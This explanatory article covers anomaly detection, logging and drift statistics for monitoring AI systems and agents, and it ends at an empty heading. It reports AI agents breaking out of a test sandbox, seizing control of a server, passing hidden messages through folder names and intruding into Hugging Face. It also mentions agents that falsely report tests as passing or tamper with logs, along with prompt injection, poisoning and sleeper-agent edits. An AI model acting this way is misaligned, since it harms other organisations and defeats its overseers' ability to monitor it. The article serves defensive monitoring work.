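# Anomaly Detection and Real-Time Threat Intelligence for Monitoring AI Systems

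## What anomaly detection and threat intelligence are

In anomaly detection, a detector compares what a system does with a record of its normal behaviour and flags the differences. Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers, methods and failures, processed so that a defender can act on it. Security teams have used both on ordinary computer networks for decades, and organisations that build or run AI now apply them to their AI systems, such as chat models that answer the public, classifiers that inspect parts in a factory, and agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an API (an interface through which one program uses another).

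Anomaly detection and threat intelligence both depend on telemetry, the records a system produces about its own operation. For an AI system, these include prompts, tool calls, network connections and logins.

### Signatures and baselines

The simplest detector compares each event against a list of signatures, which are fixed patterns of known attacks. One example in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) manual *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) is an email with the subject line "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe, which together match a known piece of malware. This check is fast and doesn't require analyzing what the file does, but it fails if the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe. An AI service that blocked only exact copies of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety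 training) would have the same weakness, because paraphrased versions would get through.

Anomaly detection starts from a baseline, the recorded or modelled pattern of normal behaviour. In the manual's example, software monitors a network for a few days or weeks and records that web traffic uses 13% of the bandwidth during working hours. If web traffic later uses far more than that, the software alerts an administrator. The main reason to use this method is that it can detect attacks nobody has seen before.

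Anomaly detection has drawbacks that signatures mostly avoid. A large monthly file transfer may fall outside the training period and later set off an alarm, and analysts often struggle to work out why an alert fired. A baseline that never changes goes stale, but if it updates continuously, an attacker who increases malicious activity slowly enough can get that activity absorbed into "normal". The attacker may also have been active while the software was still learning the baseline.

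Anomaly detection has largely the same problems in AI systems as in networks. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, says the method's limits include false alarms on rare but valid behaviour and poor performance against attacks that imitate normal use.

### Where the idea came from

*Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980) is an early statement of anomaly detection. It was a contract study for a customer that ran mainframe computers and already kept audit trails, but had designed them for accounting. The study's premise was that an analyst could use such records to establish each user's normal ranges for time of day, session length, amount of data read and files touched, then report whatever fell outside them.

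One worked example compares the hours at which five people logged on, using two days about 20 days apart. If A_i and B_i are a user's logons in hour i on the two days, then

score = Σ (A_i − B_i)², summed over the 24 hours.

The five users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, and the study's method would have flagged the users with 107 and 41 for the security officer. An erratic worker could score 107 as easily as a thief with a stolen password, so the officer can use the score only to decide whom to look at next.

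The prototype also flagged any session more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average of similar sessions. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about one session in a hundred lies that far out by chance. The study gives the rate as five in a hundred, which is the rate for 1.96 standard deviations. A detector like this therefore regularly raises alarms even when nobody is attacking.

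The study describes three kinds of user, each harder to detect than the last. A "masquerader" using someone else's account adds extra activity to that account, which should be detectable. A legitimate user who abuses access their job requires may leave no abnormal pattern at all. According to the study, no satisfactory statistical method will catch someone printing Snoopy calendars or pulling two extra records. The hardest to detect is the "clandestine" user, who has seized control of the machine and can stop it from recording. The counterparts in AI are a stolen account on a model service, an agent doing damage within its permissions, and an agent with administrator rights over the computer that holds its logs.

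Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned the approach into a general design, independent of any one machine or type of attack. The design is based on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use. This is often true, but much of the difficulty in this field comes from violations that look like normal use.

### An anomaly is not the same as a harm

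An anomaly is an observation that departs from the baseline. Anomalies can be harmful or harmless, and so can observations that match the baseline. Three of the examples below come from a technical report by OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, on an incident in summer 2026. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. The agents had access to an internal server that supplied software packages.

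| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Anomalous** | Agents that have compromised the package server sweep the internal network for open ports | A content-moderation model flags far more posts than usual because users' habits have changed |
| **Not anomalous** | Agents log in to the package server with credentials OpenAI issued to them, and use it to swap information that later helps some of them reach the internet | An agent logs in to the same server and downloads a package it needs |

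A pure anomaly detector covers the top row. It raises false alarms in the top right and misses everything in the bottom left.

The cell a case falls into depends on what the operator records. The agents in the bottom left looked normal in the login records, because their credentials were valid and they had exploited no flaw in the server. The contents of the files they left there, such as "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", would have looked much stranger.

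Cases in the top left also depend on people judging alerts correctly. A monitoring tool correctly raised an alert about the port sweep on June 27, and responders traced it to the test. The on-call staff misjudged the alert and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Eight days later, after the agents' activity had knocked the server offline, investigators found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

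Harm doesn't require malice either. Radack (2007) notes in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* that many security incidents are innocent, such as when a user mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine. OpenAI describes its agents' break-in as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Three numbers describe how well a monitor sorts harmful cases from harmless ones. Suppose an operator has 100 agent runs, knows that 10 of them were harmful, and gets these results from a monitor:

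| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- **Recall** is the share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 9 out of 90, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: 8 out of 17, or about 47%.

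A 10% false positive rate means that the monitor flags 10% of harmless runs, though people often take it to mean that 10% of alarms are false. In this example, more than half of the alarms are false because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones nine to one, and precision drops further as harmful cases get rarer. Accuracy is also misleading, since this monitor classifies 89 of the 100 runs correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 90 correctly.

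A monitor can do well on recall, false positive rate or precision and still do badly on another. If 10% of runs are harmful, flagging every run gives perfect recall, but the false positive rate is 100% and precision is only 10%. Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Lowering that threshold usually catches more harm but wastes more of the reviewers' time.

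*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for an AI model that assesses photographs of welds on car axles at Renault. The monitor checks whether each photo is too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model to be reliable. LNE, a French testing laboratory, tested the monitor on 11,000 images. Recall ranged from 90% for vertical blur to 100% for overbright images, but precision ranged from 68% to 79%, so between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false.

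LNE counted an image as a positive if it had medium or heavy noise, regardless of what the model concluded about the weld. The 100% is therefore recall on anomalies, and it doesn't cover sharp, well-lit photos that the model misjudges. Readers need to know what the testers counted as a positive before they can interpret a recall figure.

### Indicators, methods and attackers

Threat intelligence adds evidence from outside an operator's own system. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), another NIST manual, distinguishes it from raw threat information, which becomes intelligence once someone has combined, analysed or enriched it enough to support a decision. For example, a list of internet addresses is closer to intelligence when it includes a note on who used them, when, and for what.

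Threat intelligence describes attacks at several levels. An indicator is a specific observable sign of an attack, such as an address, an account, a file's digital fingerprint or a reused prompt. A method is how the attacker uses particular tools, in what order and against which weakness. Security writers call methods "tactics, techniques and procedures" (TTPs), which run from the general to the very detailed. The attacker, or "threat actor", is the person or group responsible.

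A company can know how an attack was carried out without knowing who was behind it, as the same summer's events show. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes the method in some detail. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face had also extracted indicators from its logs, but all it knew about the attacker was that it was an autonomous system of AI agents running on an unidentified model. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests on July 20.

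By then, Hugging Face had fixed the vulnerability and revoked the affected credentials, neither of which required knowing who the attacker was. Knowing that can help defenders decide whom to contact and work out what the attacker wanted. An indicator is the easiest of the three to use because a machine can search for it immediately, but it is also usually the easiest for an attacker to change. For example, creating a new account is easier than finding a new way in.

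### What "real time" means

Vendors and policies use the phrase loosely. In practice it covers three arrangements, and they offer very different protection.

A monitor that **blocks before an action** inspects a prompt or a proposed tool call and can stop it. For networks, Radack distinguishes intrusion detection systems, which identify possible incidents, from prevention systems, which can also try to stop them. OpenAI has classifiers meant to keep its public models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, but it ran the 2026 tests without them to measure the models' full capabilities.

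With **alerting within minutes**, the action goes ahead, but a person hears about it soon enough to limit the damage. After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

**Reviewing afterwards** means that someone reads the records hours, days or weeks later. The 1980 prototype ran once a day, when the accounting files turned over. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on July 19.

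Blocking is the hardest to do well because every false positive stops legitimate work. During Hugging Face's investigation, its staff submitted the attacker's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company switched to running an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) on its own machines.

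Blocking can also use only the evidence available at that moment. Kaakai and Raffi distinguish monitors by the period they examine. A single output outside its permitted range can be detected immediately, but detecting that an output has begun to oscillate takes several readings, so they propose a second monitor that examines a recent window and a third that projects the trend forward. They had test results only for the immediate kind. An agent's run poses a similar problem, since each step may look acceptable until somebody reads the steps together. Later review is therefore useful even where blocking exists.

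### How each feeds the other

An anomaly that one organisation finds can become a signature that others check for. Johnson and colleagues quote security practitioners, who describe this as "one organization's detection" becoming "another's prevention".

The Hugging Face case illustrates the first half of that path. The company uses a language model for triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to dismiss, investigate or act on at once. A correlation among several signals exposed the intrusion, for which nobody had a signature. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and extract indicators, which took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect. Another dataset host that received those indicators could search its own logs for them without a baseline or statistics. If it also received the intrusion method, it could check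 whether its own upload software had the same two weaknesses.

Threat intelligence also improves anomaly detection. Scarfone and Mell note that administrators can sometimes remove known malicious activity from a baseline, and an outside report is one way to learn that the activity was malicious. Operators can also learn from reports what to record. Few people would have thought to log folder names on a package server before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents began using them to pass messages.

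Operators build a monitoring system in roughly this order. They first decide what to watch and which telemetry to keep, because a detector can't flag what wasn't recorded. They then set a baseline and choose how to score departures from it in a model's inputs, outputs or activations (the numbers computed inside it as it works). For agents, a person or another model also reviews the trajectory, the ordered record of a run, for harm that no single step reveals. The operator then sets alarm thresholds and decides who responds and what they have the authority to shut down. When an attack is found, analysts identify its indicators and methods and share them, often through a membership body set up for that purpose. Testers attack the monitor to find out what it misses, and the operator checks the system against the security frameworks and laws that call for it.

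## Deciding what to watch and what to log

The mainframe customer in the 1980 study had plenty of records, but had designed them for accounting. An AI operator can make the same mistake by keeping only response times, error codes and counts of tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for). Those records help with outages and invoices, but they won't show why an agent uploaded a file. Operators do better to list the threats first, then work out what evidence each would leave and where.

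### MITRE ATLAS

The best-known public catalogue of attack methods on AI systems is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). MITRE is a US non-profit that also maintains ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker wants at a given stage. For example, poisoning training data is one technique for "persistence", the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics and grades techniques by the evidence for them, from "feasible" (researchers have shown that the technique works) to "realized" (attackers have used it), which helps an operator decide what to cover first.

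The MITRE ATLAS catalogue grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 101 in the May 2026 edition (MITRE, 2026). Much of the growth concerns agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that updates now come out monthly, so a logging plan needs regular review too.

ATLAS recommends that operators log the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it also recommends logging intermediate steps and decisions, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. This is a reasonable minimum, though ATLAS doesn't specify how much detail to keep.

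A bigger gap for this purpose is that ATLAS describes every tactic as something an adversary is trying to do. Gradual change in a model's inputs involves no adversary, and neither does an agent that exceeds its task on its own initiative, so operators have to add both to the list themselves. Other catalogues don't obviously fill the gap. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft, also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. ATT&CK gained AI-focused techniques in October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), but it too catalogues what adversaries do.

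No team can watch for a hundred attack techniques equally well. MITRE (2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, mapped them to ATLAS, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depended on. These are good techniques to log first, because a record of one can reveal several kinds of attack.

### Working back from seven threats

Some users ask a model for help with crime. The evidence is in the prompts and answers, but a single request is often ambiguous, since a security tester and a thief may both ask how to list the valid accounts on a network. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity up to March 2026. The least skilled users employed about 16 distinct techniques on average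 and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Whether they used a chat window, an API or a coding tool did not matter either. Higher-risk users often differed in the stage of the attack at which they used AI. About 67% of the accounts studied used it for preparation such as writing malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. To see that difference, an operator needs the content of requests, in order, linked to an account. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could document well, so users who hid better may behave differently.

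In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The user's prompt is harmless, and the final answer may be too. The evidence is in the text a tool returned and what the agent did next, so the log must include that text and label where it came from. In agents with long-term memory, an injected instruction can stay in memory and take effect in a later session. MITRE advises operators to record the source of every memory update, keep earlier versions, and look for unusually frequent updates.

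Data poisoning happens before deployment, when an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. Logs from the deployed model may contain nothing odd until an input includes the attacker's trigger. The useful records are a history of each dataset, showing its source and every change made to it, and a list of the components that went into the model.

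An attacker can also tamper with the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's computing units, could turn a capable model into a "sleeper agent" with a hidden payload. Microsoft's researchers also found that frontier AI agents could spot the anomalous edits by inspecting the weights (the numbers that make up the model). It takes less work to store a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This only catches tampering after the operator took the hash, so it doesn't help if the file was already compromised when it arrived.

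Model theft takes two forms that leave different evidence. A thief can copy the weights, which for a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each means moving 200 gigabytes, and that should stand out in network and storage logs. A thief can also send the model many questions and train a copy on the answers. The operator can't see the training, which happens on the thief's computers, and each question looks ordinary, so the operator needs query volumes by account and some way to link accounts that belong to the same person.

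Gradual change in inputs, or drift, cannot be detected from a single record. If the lamps above a production line slowly dim, each photograph looks much like the one before it. To detect drift, the operator has to keep a reference sample from when the model worked well and summary measurements for each week since. Inputs can change without making the model less accurate, so the operator also needs some correct answers, such as manual inspection results, to check the model's accuracy.

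The last threat is an agent that exceeds its task. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a case from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved. It made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour and disrupted live business transactions. To recognise this kind of failure, a reviewer needs the task as the user gave it, the agent's permissions, and running totals of calls and cost.

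Published research is a poor guide to dividing effort among these records. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025 in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. About 66% dealt with attacks on the agent's inputs, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% with weaknesses in its actions, such as tool misuse or escape from an isolated environment. An operator who divided logging effort the same way would record prompts in great detail but almost none of the agent's actions.

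### What each layer of telemetry shows

| Layer | Threats that show there | Threats that usually don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts and outputs** | Open misuse; prompt injection, if the log includes text from tools; drift, across many inputs | Theft of the weights; poisoning before the trigger appears; misuse split into innocent-looking requests |
| **Reasoning** | An agent that writes down a plan to exceed its task or follow an injected instruction | Theft; drift; anything the model does without writing about it |
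| **Tool calls** | An agent exceeding its task; the action that follows an injection | Misuse in plain chat; drift; whatever a script does once the agent has started it |
| **Identity and permissions** | Stolen accounts; unfamiliar credentials; unusual access to model files or training data | Harm that stays within valid permissions; drift |
| **Network and host** | Copying of weights; tampering with model files; unexpected programs and connections | Harmful text; theft by ordinary queries; data leaving through an approved site |
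| **Account history** | Repeated misuse; theft by mass querying; groups of accounts acting together | A first offence on a new account; prompt injection, where the account holder is the victim; poisoning |

The reasoning layer is the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. It is the only layer where a purpose may appear explicitly. However, the chain of thought can omit what drove the model's decision, and an operator that rents a model may receive only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing.

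One of Mandiant's security tests, which Help Net Security also describes, shows why a single layer is rarely enough. The testers told a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The assistant then copied sensitive internal code there. GitHub was on the company's approved list, so a network log of site names would have shown only a permitted connection. The full tool call would have included the outside repository's address, and an identity log could have shown a token that the company never issued. The prompt log would have contained the testers' claim, but a reviewer could only have judged it by asking whether such a test existed.

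Network records are still worth keeping. RAND, a US research institute, recommends automated anomaly detection on incoming and outgoing traffic, because unusual patterns may indicate resource abuse, unauthorised access or inputs crafted to manipulate the model. In the Mandiant test, GitHub was not an unusual destination, but the volume of data sent there might have been unusual.

### Worked example: a coding agent with a shell

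Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent searches for the error message, opens a forum page, and runs an installation command it finds there. The installed package sends the developer's cloud credentials to an outside server. A colleague notices a week later, but by then the forum page is gone.

To work out what happened, investigators would need roughly these fields:

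| Record | Fields | Use in this case |
|---|---|---|
| **Run** | Run number, user, time, task exactly as typed, any other agent that started the run | The developer never asked for a new package |
| **Setup** | Model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tool definitions, settings, version of the code, software image | Investigators can rebuild the starting point |
| **Permissions** | Identifiers of the credentials within reach (never the secrets themselves), approved sites, actions that need approval | Whether the agent needed access to cloud credentials at all |
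| **Model calls** | New text and its source, output, any available reasoning, points where software shortened the context | Whether the agent took the forum text as an instruction |
| **Tool calls** | Full command, directory, times, exit code, output, file changes, who approved it | The installation command and its result |
| **Outside content** | Address, time, page as received, text version given to the model, hash | The forum page, after its deletion |
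| **Host and network** | Programs started, files read, connections made | The package opening the credentials file and contacting the server |
| **Response** | Alerts, who saw them, what they decided | Whether anybody could have stopped it |

In a commentary for SC Media, Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani, co-founders of the AI assurance firm AIUC, argue for saving outside content because investigators may be unable to reconstruct what the agent saw if a page changes or disappears. They also want a record of how people and security systems responded. Their firm has a commercial interest in better incident data, but their reason for saving pages is sound regardless. The operator should keep both the original page and the version the model received, because a model can read an instruction in white text on a white background that a person using a browser can't see.

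Host records are especially important when an agent has shell access. When an agent installs software, the tool log contains one short line, but that command can start dozens of other programs that the agent never called by name. A script that the agent writes and runs can do the same, so the log needs to include the script's contents at the time it ran.

Replaying a run means stepping through the stored inputs and outputs in order. Running the model again can't replace this, because models usually choose their words partly at random and the second run may go differently. New runs are useful for testing a cause, though. Investigators could restart from the step before the forum page, perhaps 20 times with the page and 20 times without it. If the agent installs the package only when the page is present, the page is very likely the cause.

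### Common log formats

An organisation that uses several models and agent frameworks will want all their logs in one format, or it will have to write each detection rule several times. The main effort to create a common format is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation such as a model call or a tool call. Linked spans form a trace, which can cover an agent's whole trajectory. The project's "semantic conventions" set the field names, so that the model's provider, for example, has the same label in every log.

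Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI into their own repository in June 2026. As of August 21, they still had "Development" status and no official release, but their content has grown quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools), 1.40 added document retrieval, and 1.41 added reasoning tokens.

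Version 1.37 also renamed the model provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under the transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software that already used version 1.36 or earlier keeps its old format by default. Two agents in the same company can therefore record the provider under different names, and a rule that searches for the new name will miss the older agent's records without raising an error. Until the conventions settle, it seems sensible to store the version number with each record and convert all records to one format on arrival.

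Adding the conventions to an agent framework is also slow. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions and Weaver* (2026) describes an attempt to hand much of the work to AI agents. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code. A tool called Weaver then checks the telemetry the code produces, and engineers review the result.

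### Storage and sampling

Agents produce far more telemetry than ordinary software, and careless storage makes it worse. Many agents resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of n steps adds k tokens, storing every prompt in full takes

k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

Logging the full conversation at every step of a 200-step run, with 1,000 new tokens per step, stores 20.1 million tokens. Storing only the new text takes 200,000, about a hundredth as much, and loses nothing as long as the log also records when the software shortened or summarised the conversation.

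Some teams save money by keeping only a sample. Snowflake warns, in a companion announcement to *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, that sampling leaves gaps just when teams need the data. Snowflake sells data storage, but the warning is fair. An operator that keeps a random 10% of runs can't achieve more than about 10% recall in later review, however good the reviewers are. Keeping a random 10% of individual steps is worse, because if the harm shows only when someone reads three steps together, the chance of having kept all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Operators lose less useful data if they cut bulky content from low-risk runs but keep the full sequence of actions.

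### Logs that the agent can change

An agent with administrator rights can delete or rewrite any log on its own machine. The 1980 study raised this concern about human intruders, and in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents gained that level of control over a server. The usual remedy is to send each record immediately to a separate system, where the agent's credentials let it do no more than add entries. Each entry can also include a hash of the one before it, so a deletion breaks the chain. Investigators should treat a sudden stop in logging as a warning in itself.

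Who writes the record also matters. An agent might report that all tests passed when they didn't, so the log should take the output directly from the test program. Snowflake's product similarly routes tool calls through a gateway outside the agent. The gateway records the identity behind each call and whether it succeeded, failed or broke a policy. It can't record calls that bypass it, though, and an agent with access to a shell has many ways to make them.

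Records from the operating system can cover some of that gap. OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of a tool that observes running Linux applications without changes to their source code. It collects measurements such as request rates, errors and connections between services. These can help an operator spot unexpected traffic, but the operator still needs security logs of files and programs. An agent with full control of the machine could switch off the tool or the logs.

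### Privacy and retention

A log detailed enough for replay will contain medical questions, unreleased code and passwords that a program happened to print. Operators can strip out recognisable secrets before storage, limit who may open the content, and delete content sooner than the basic record of who did what and when. These measures reduce the harm from a leak or a nosy employee, but they also make investigations harder.

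How long to keep logs depends on how long problems take to discover. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a week after it ended, by which time logs kept for only three days would no longer have covered it. Poisoning may go unnoticed for months. Legal duties can also set a minimum period.

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, was an early attempt to learn from conversations without having people read them. AI models read them instead (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). Claude summarises the conversations, the system groups similar ones into clusters, and Claude analyses the clusters (Willison, 2024, *Clio*, a blog post about the paper). The aim is to filter out private details well before a human analyst sees anything. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size, and there are also automated privacy checks (Anthropic, *How does Clio analyze usage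 patterns while protecting user data?*).

The method suits problems that only show up in bulk. If 300 accounts each ask for one enthusiastic restaurant review, no single request deserves an alarm, but a cluster of near-identical requests suggests a fake-review business. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find coordinated abuse of this general kind, and to look for unexpected problems during events such as product launches. However, clusters must reach a minimum size, and one person planning one serious crime doesn't form a cluster, so Clio can't replace monitors that examine individual conversations. The summaries are also only as reliable as the model that writes them.

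Anthropic still gives Clio as an example of how it analyses usage. Its later study of banned accounts also began with summaries, but these described each account's activity. Analysts extracted attack techniques from the summaries, recording 13,873 actions in all, and Anthropic anonymised the data before publishing its analysis. This method keeps far more detail about each person than Clio's clusters do, which is easier to justify for accounts already banned for abuse than for the general public.

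### Models on other people's hardware

All of this assumes that whoever runs the model wants logs. When people run an open-weight model privately, its developer receives no prompts, tool calls or account history. A company that runs such a model can log everything itself, but a criminal has no reason to. Hugging Face benefited from the same privacy when it analysed the July intrusion using an open-weight model that was not subject to any provider's safeguards.

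The gap also limits what anyone knows about misuse. Anthropic could study 832 accounts because their owners used its service. If they had used a downloaded model instead, there would have been no accounts to ban or count, so figures from hosted services leave out an unknown amount of misuse. A site that distributes weights may know who downloaded them, but people can pass copies on. Most of the remaining evidence is in the victims' logs.

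Responsible operators of open-weight models may have little information about a model's datasets, architecture and training code, as Help Net Security notes. Even if they log every prompt from the first day, they may lack the records that would help them find poisoning. They can use a hash to confirm that they have the file the developer published, and they may find crude tampering by inspecting the weights, but they can't reconstruct a dataset history that the developer never released.

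## Measuring departures from normal in inputs, outputs and activations

The operator needs a number that rises when behaviour changes, because even complete logs don't show the change by themselves. The 1980 study calculated one by squaring the differences between users' logon hours. Newer methods use different calculations, but they also score new data by its distance from a reference sample.

### Building a baseline

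The operator first picks something to measure. For inputs, it might be a prompt's length, topic, or embedding (a list of several hundred numbers that represents the text's meaning). For outputs, it might be the share of requests the model refuses. Whoever runs the model can also measure its activations, but customers of a hosted model usually can't.

The reference sample has to cover the normal range of use. The Alan Turing Institute warns that this is hard for systems with seasonal patterns or naturally high variability. An operator of an office assistant may have to compare Monday morning use only with other Monday mornings, which leaves less data for each comparison.

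The reference should also be much larger than the batches the operator compares with it. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulates a language model that sorts prompts into five categories, with a reference of 20,000 past prompts and 3,000 new prompts each week. With a reference this large, the monitor can treat the reference's category percentages as exact and account only for chance variation in the new week's prompts.

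A baseline can come from testing the model rather than from past traffic. Kaakai and Raffi varied the brightness and blur of weld photographs until the model's performance dropped sharply, and set the limits at those points. This kind of baseline doesn't flag changes that don't hurt performance, but the operator needs to know the correct answers to build it.

### Comparing two batches

According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, commercial monitoring tools for language models have converged on the population stability index (PSI) for categories and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test for continuous measurements.

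If p_i is the reference share of category i and q_i is its share in the new batch, then

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) · ln(q_i / p_i).

In the five-category simulation, the reference shares are 25%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 15%. If the shares in a new week are 20%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 30%, the five terms are 0.011, 0, 0.014, 0.014 and 0.104, and the PSI is about 0.14. The last category, whose share doubled, contributes nearly three quarters of the total, so the operator would investigate it first.

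The usual alarm level is 0.2, so this week would not trigger an alarm. Yet of the 3,000 prompts, 900 fall in the last category, where the operator expected 450, and that difference is too large to be due to chance. The 0.2 level is a convention about how large a shift deserves attention, and it does not depend on sample size.

Small batches cause the opposite problem. With ten categories and a large reference, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n records. For 50 records that is 0.18, close to the alarm level. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured the effect by drawing 30 daily batches from an unchanging census dataset, so every alarm was false. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on about 12 days with 150. With 200 records there were fewer than two false alarms, and above that almost none.

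The KS test works on ordered measurements such as a safety classifier's score. F(x) is the share of values at or below x, and the test finds the widest gap between the two batches:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|.

Suppose 90% of reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 78% of new ones are. If this is the widest gap at any score, D is 0.12. With two batches of 500, D would exceed about 1.36 × √(2/500), or 0.086, by chance 5% of the time, so the test uses that as its cut-off and raises an alarm. With two batches of 100, the cut-off is 0.19, so the same gap doesn't raise an alarm.

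Singh rates KS as the best overall of the five detectors tested. It caught up to 90% of days with drift and gave false alarms on no more than 0.4 days in 30. The false alarm rate looks too low, since a single test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. The detailed tables also show identical false alarms with and without a correction for running many tests, although Singh describes a large reduction in the text. The PSI result is safer to rely on, because a simple calculation gives much the same result.

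PSI and KS examine one measurement at a time, which is awkward for an embedding with 768 numbers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It first needs a similarity function, usually

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting σ controls how quickly it falls. Then

MMD² = (average k within the new batch) + (average k within the reference) − 2 × (average k between the two).

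If both batches come from the same source, a new text is about as similar to the reference texts as to the other new ones, and the terms cancel. If the new texts form a group of their own, the last term shrinks and MMD rises. To find out how high MMD can get by chance, the software pools the two batches, splits the pool at random many times, and recalculates MMD for each split.

MMD takes more computation than the simpler tests because it compares every pair of samples, and two batches of 500 contain about half a million pairs. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that an approximation needing less computation gave the same results as full MMD when deciding whether artificial 768-dimensional embeddings had drifted, in cases with no drift, mild drift and severe drift.

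MMD can also miss a change that affects only one measurement. When Singh shifted the ages in the census data by up to 20 years and left everything else alone, MMD with default settings almost never detected the change. An operator who uses MMD on embeddings should still run single-measurement tests on a few important quantities.

### What batch tests find in AI traffic

The best evidence on safety systems comes from *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), which applied the KS test to the scores of four classifiers, comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. In 86.8% of 800 runs, which covered five kinds of shift, the monitor detected the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without it. With a window of 100 scores, it raised the alarm about 40 prompts after the change.

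This test was fairly easy because the reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so the scores would have moved even if the classifier was working perfectly. The KS statistic can't distinguish a rise in attacks from a faulty classifier, and either can set off the alarm. On mixed production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong reset the alarm threshold using representative traffic.

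After an alarm, Leong's system estimated how much more common each kind of input had become, in order to correct for the shift. For three of the four classifiers, the text embeddings had so many dimensions that the estimator could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every prompt the same minimum weight, so the correction did nothing, and the system reported no error. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped on the only type of shift Leong retested.

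Outputs can drift even when users haven't changed. *The Dice Roll Method* cites earlier work showing that ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed between snapshots while the version label stayed the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other sources of drift, including the documents a model retrieves, its tools, and its refusal policy. An operator can narrow down the cause by sending the system the same few hundred prompts every week. If the answers change, the cause is in the system rather than its users.

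### Accumulating evidence over time

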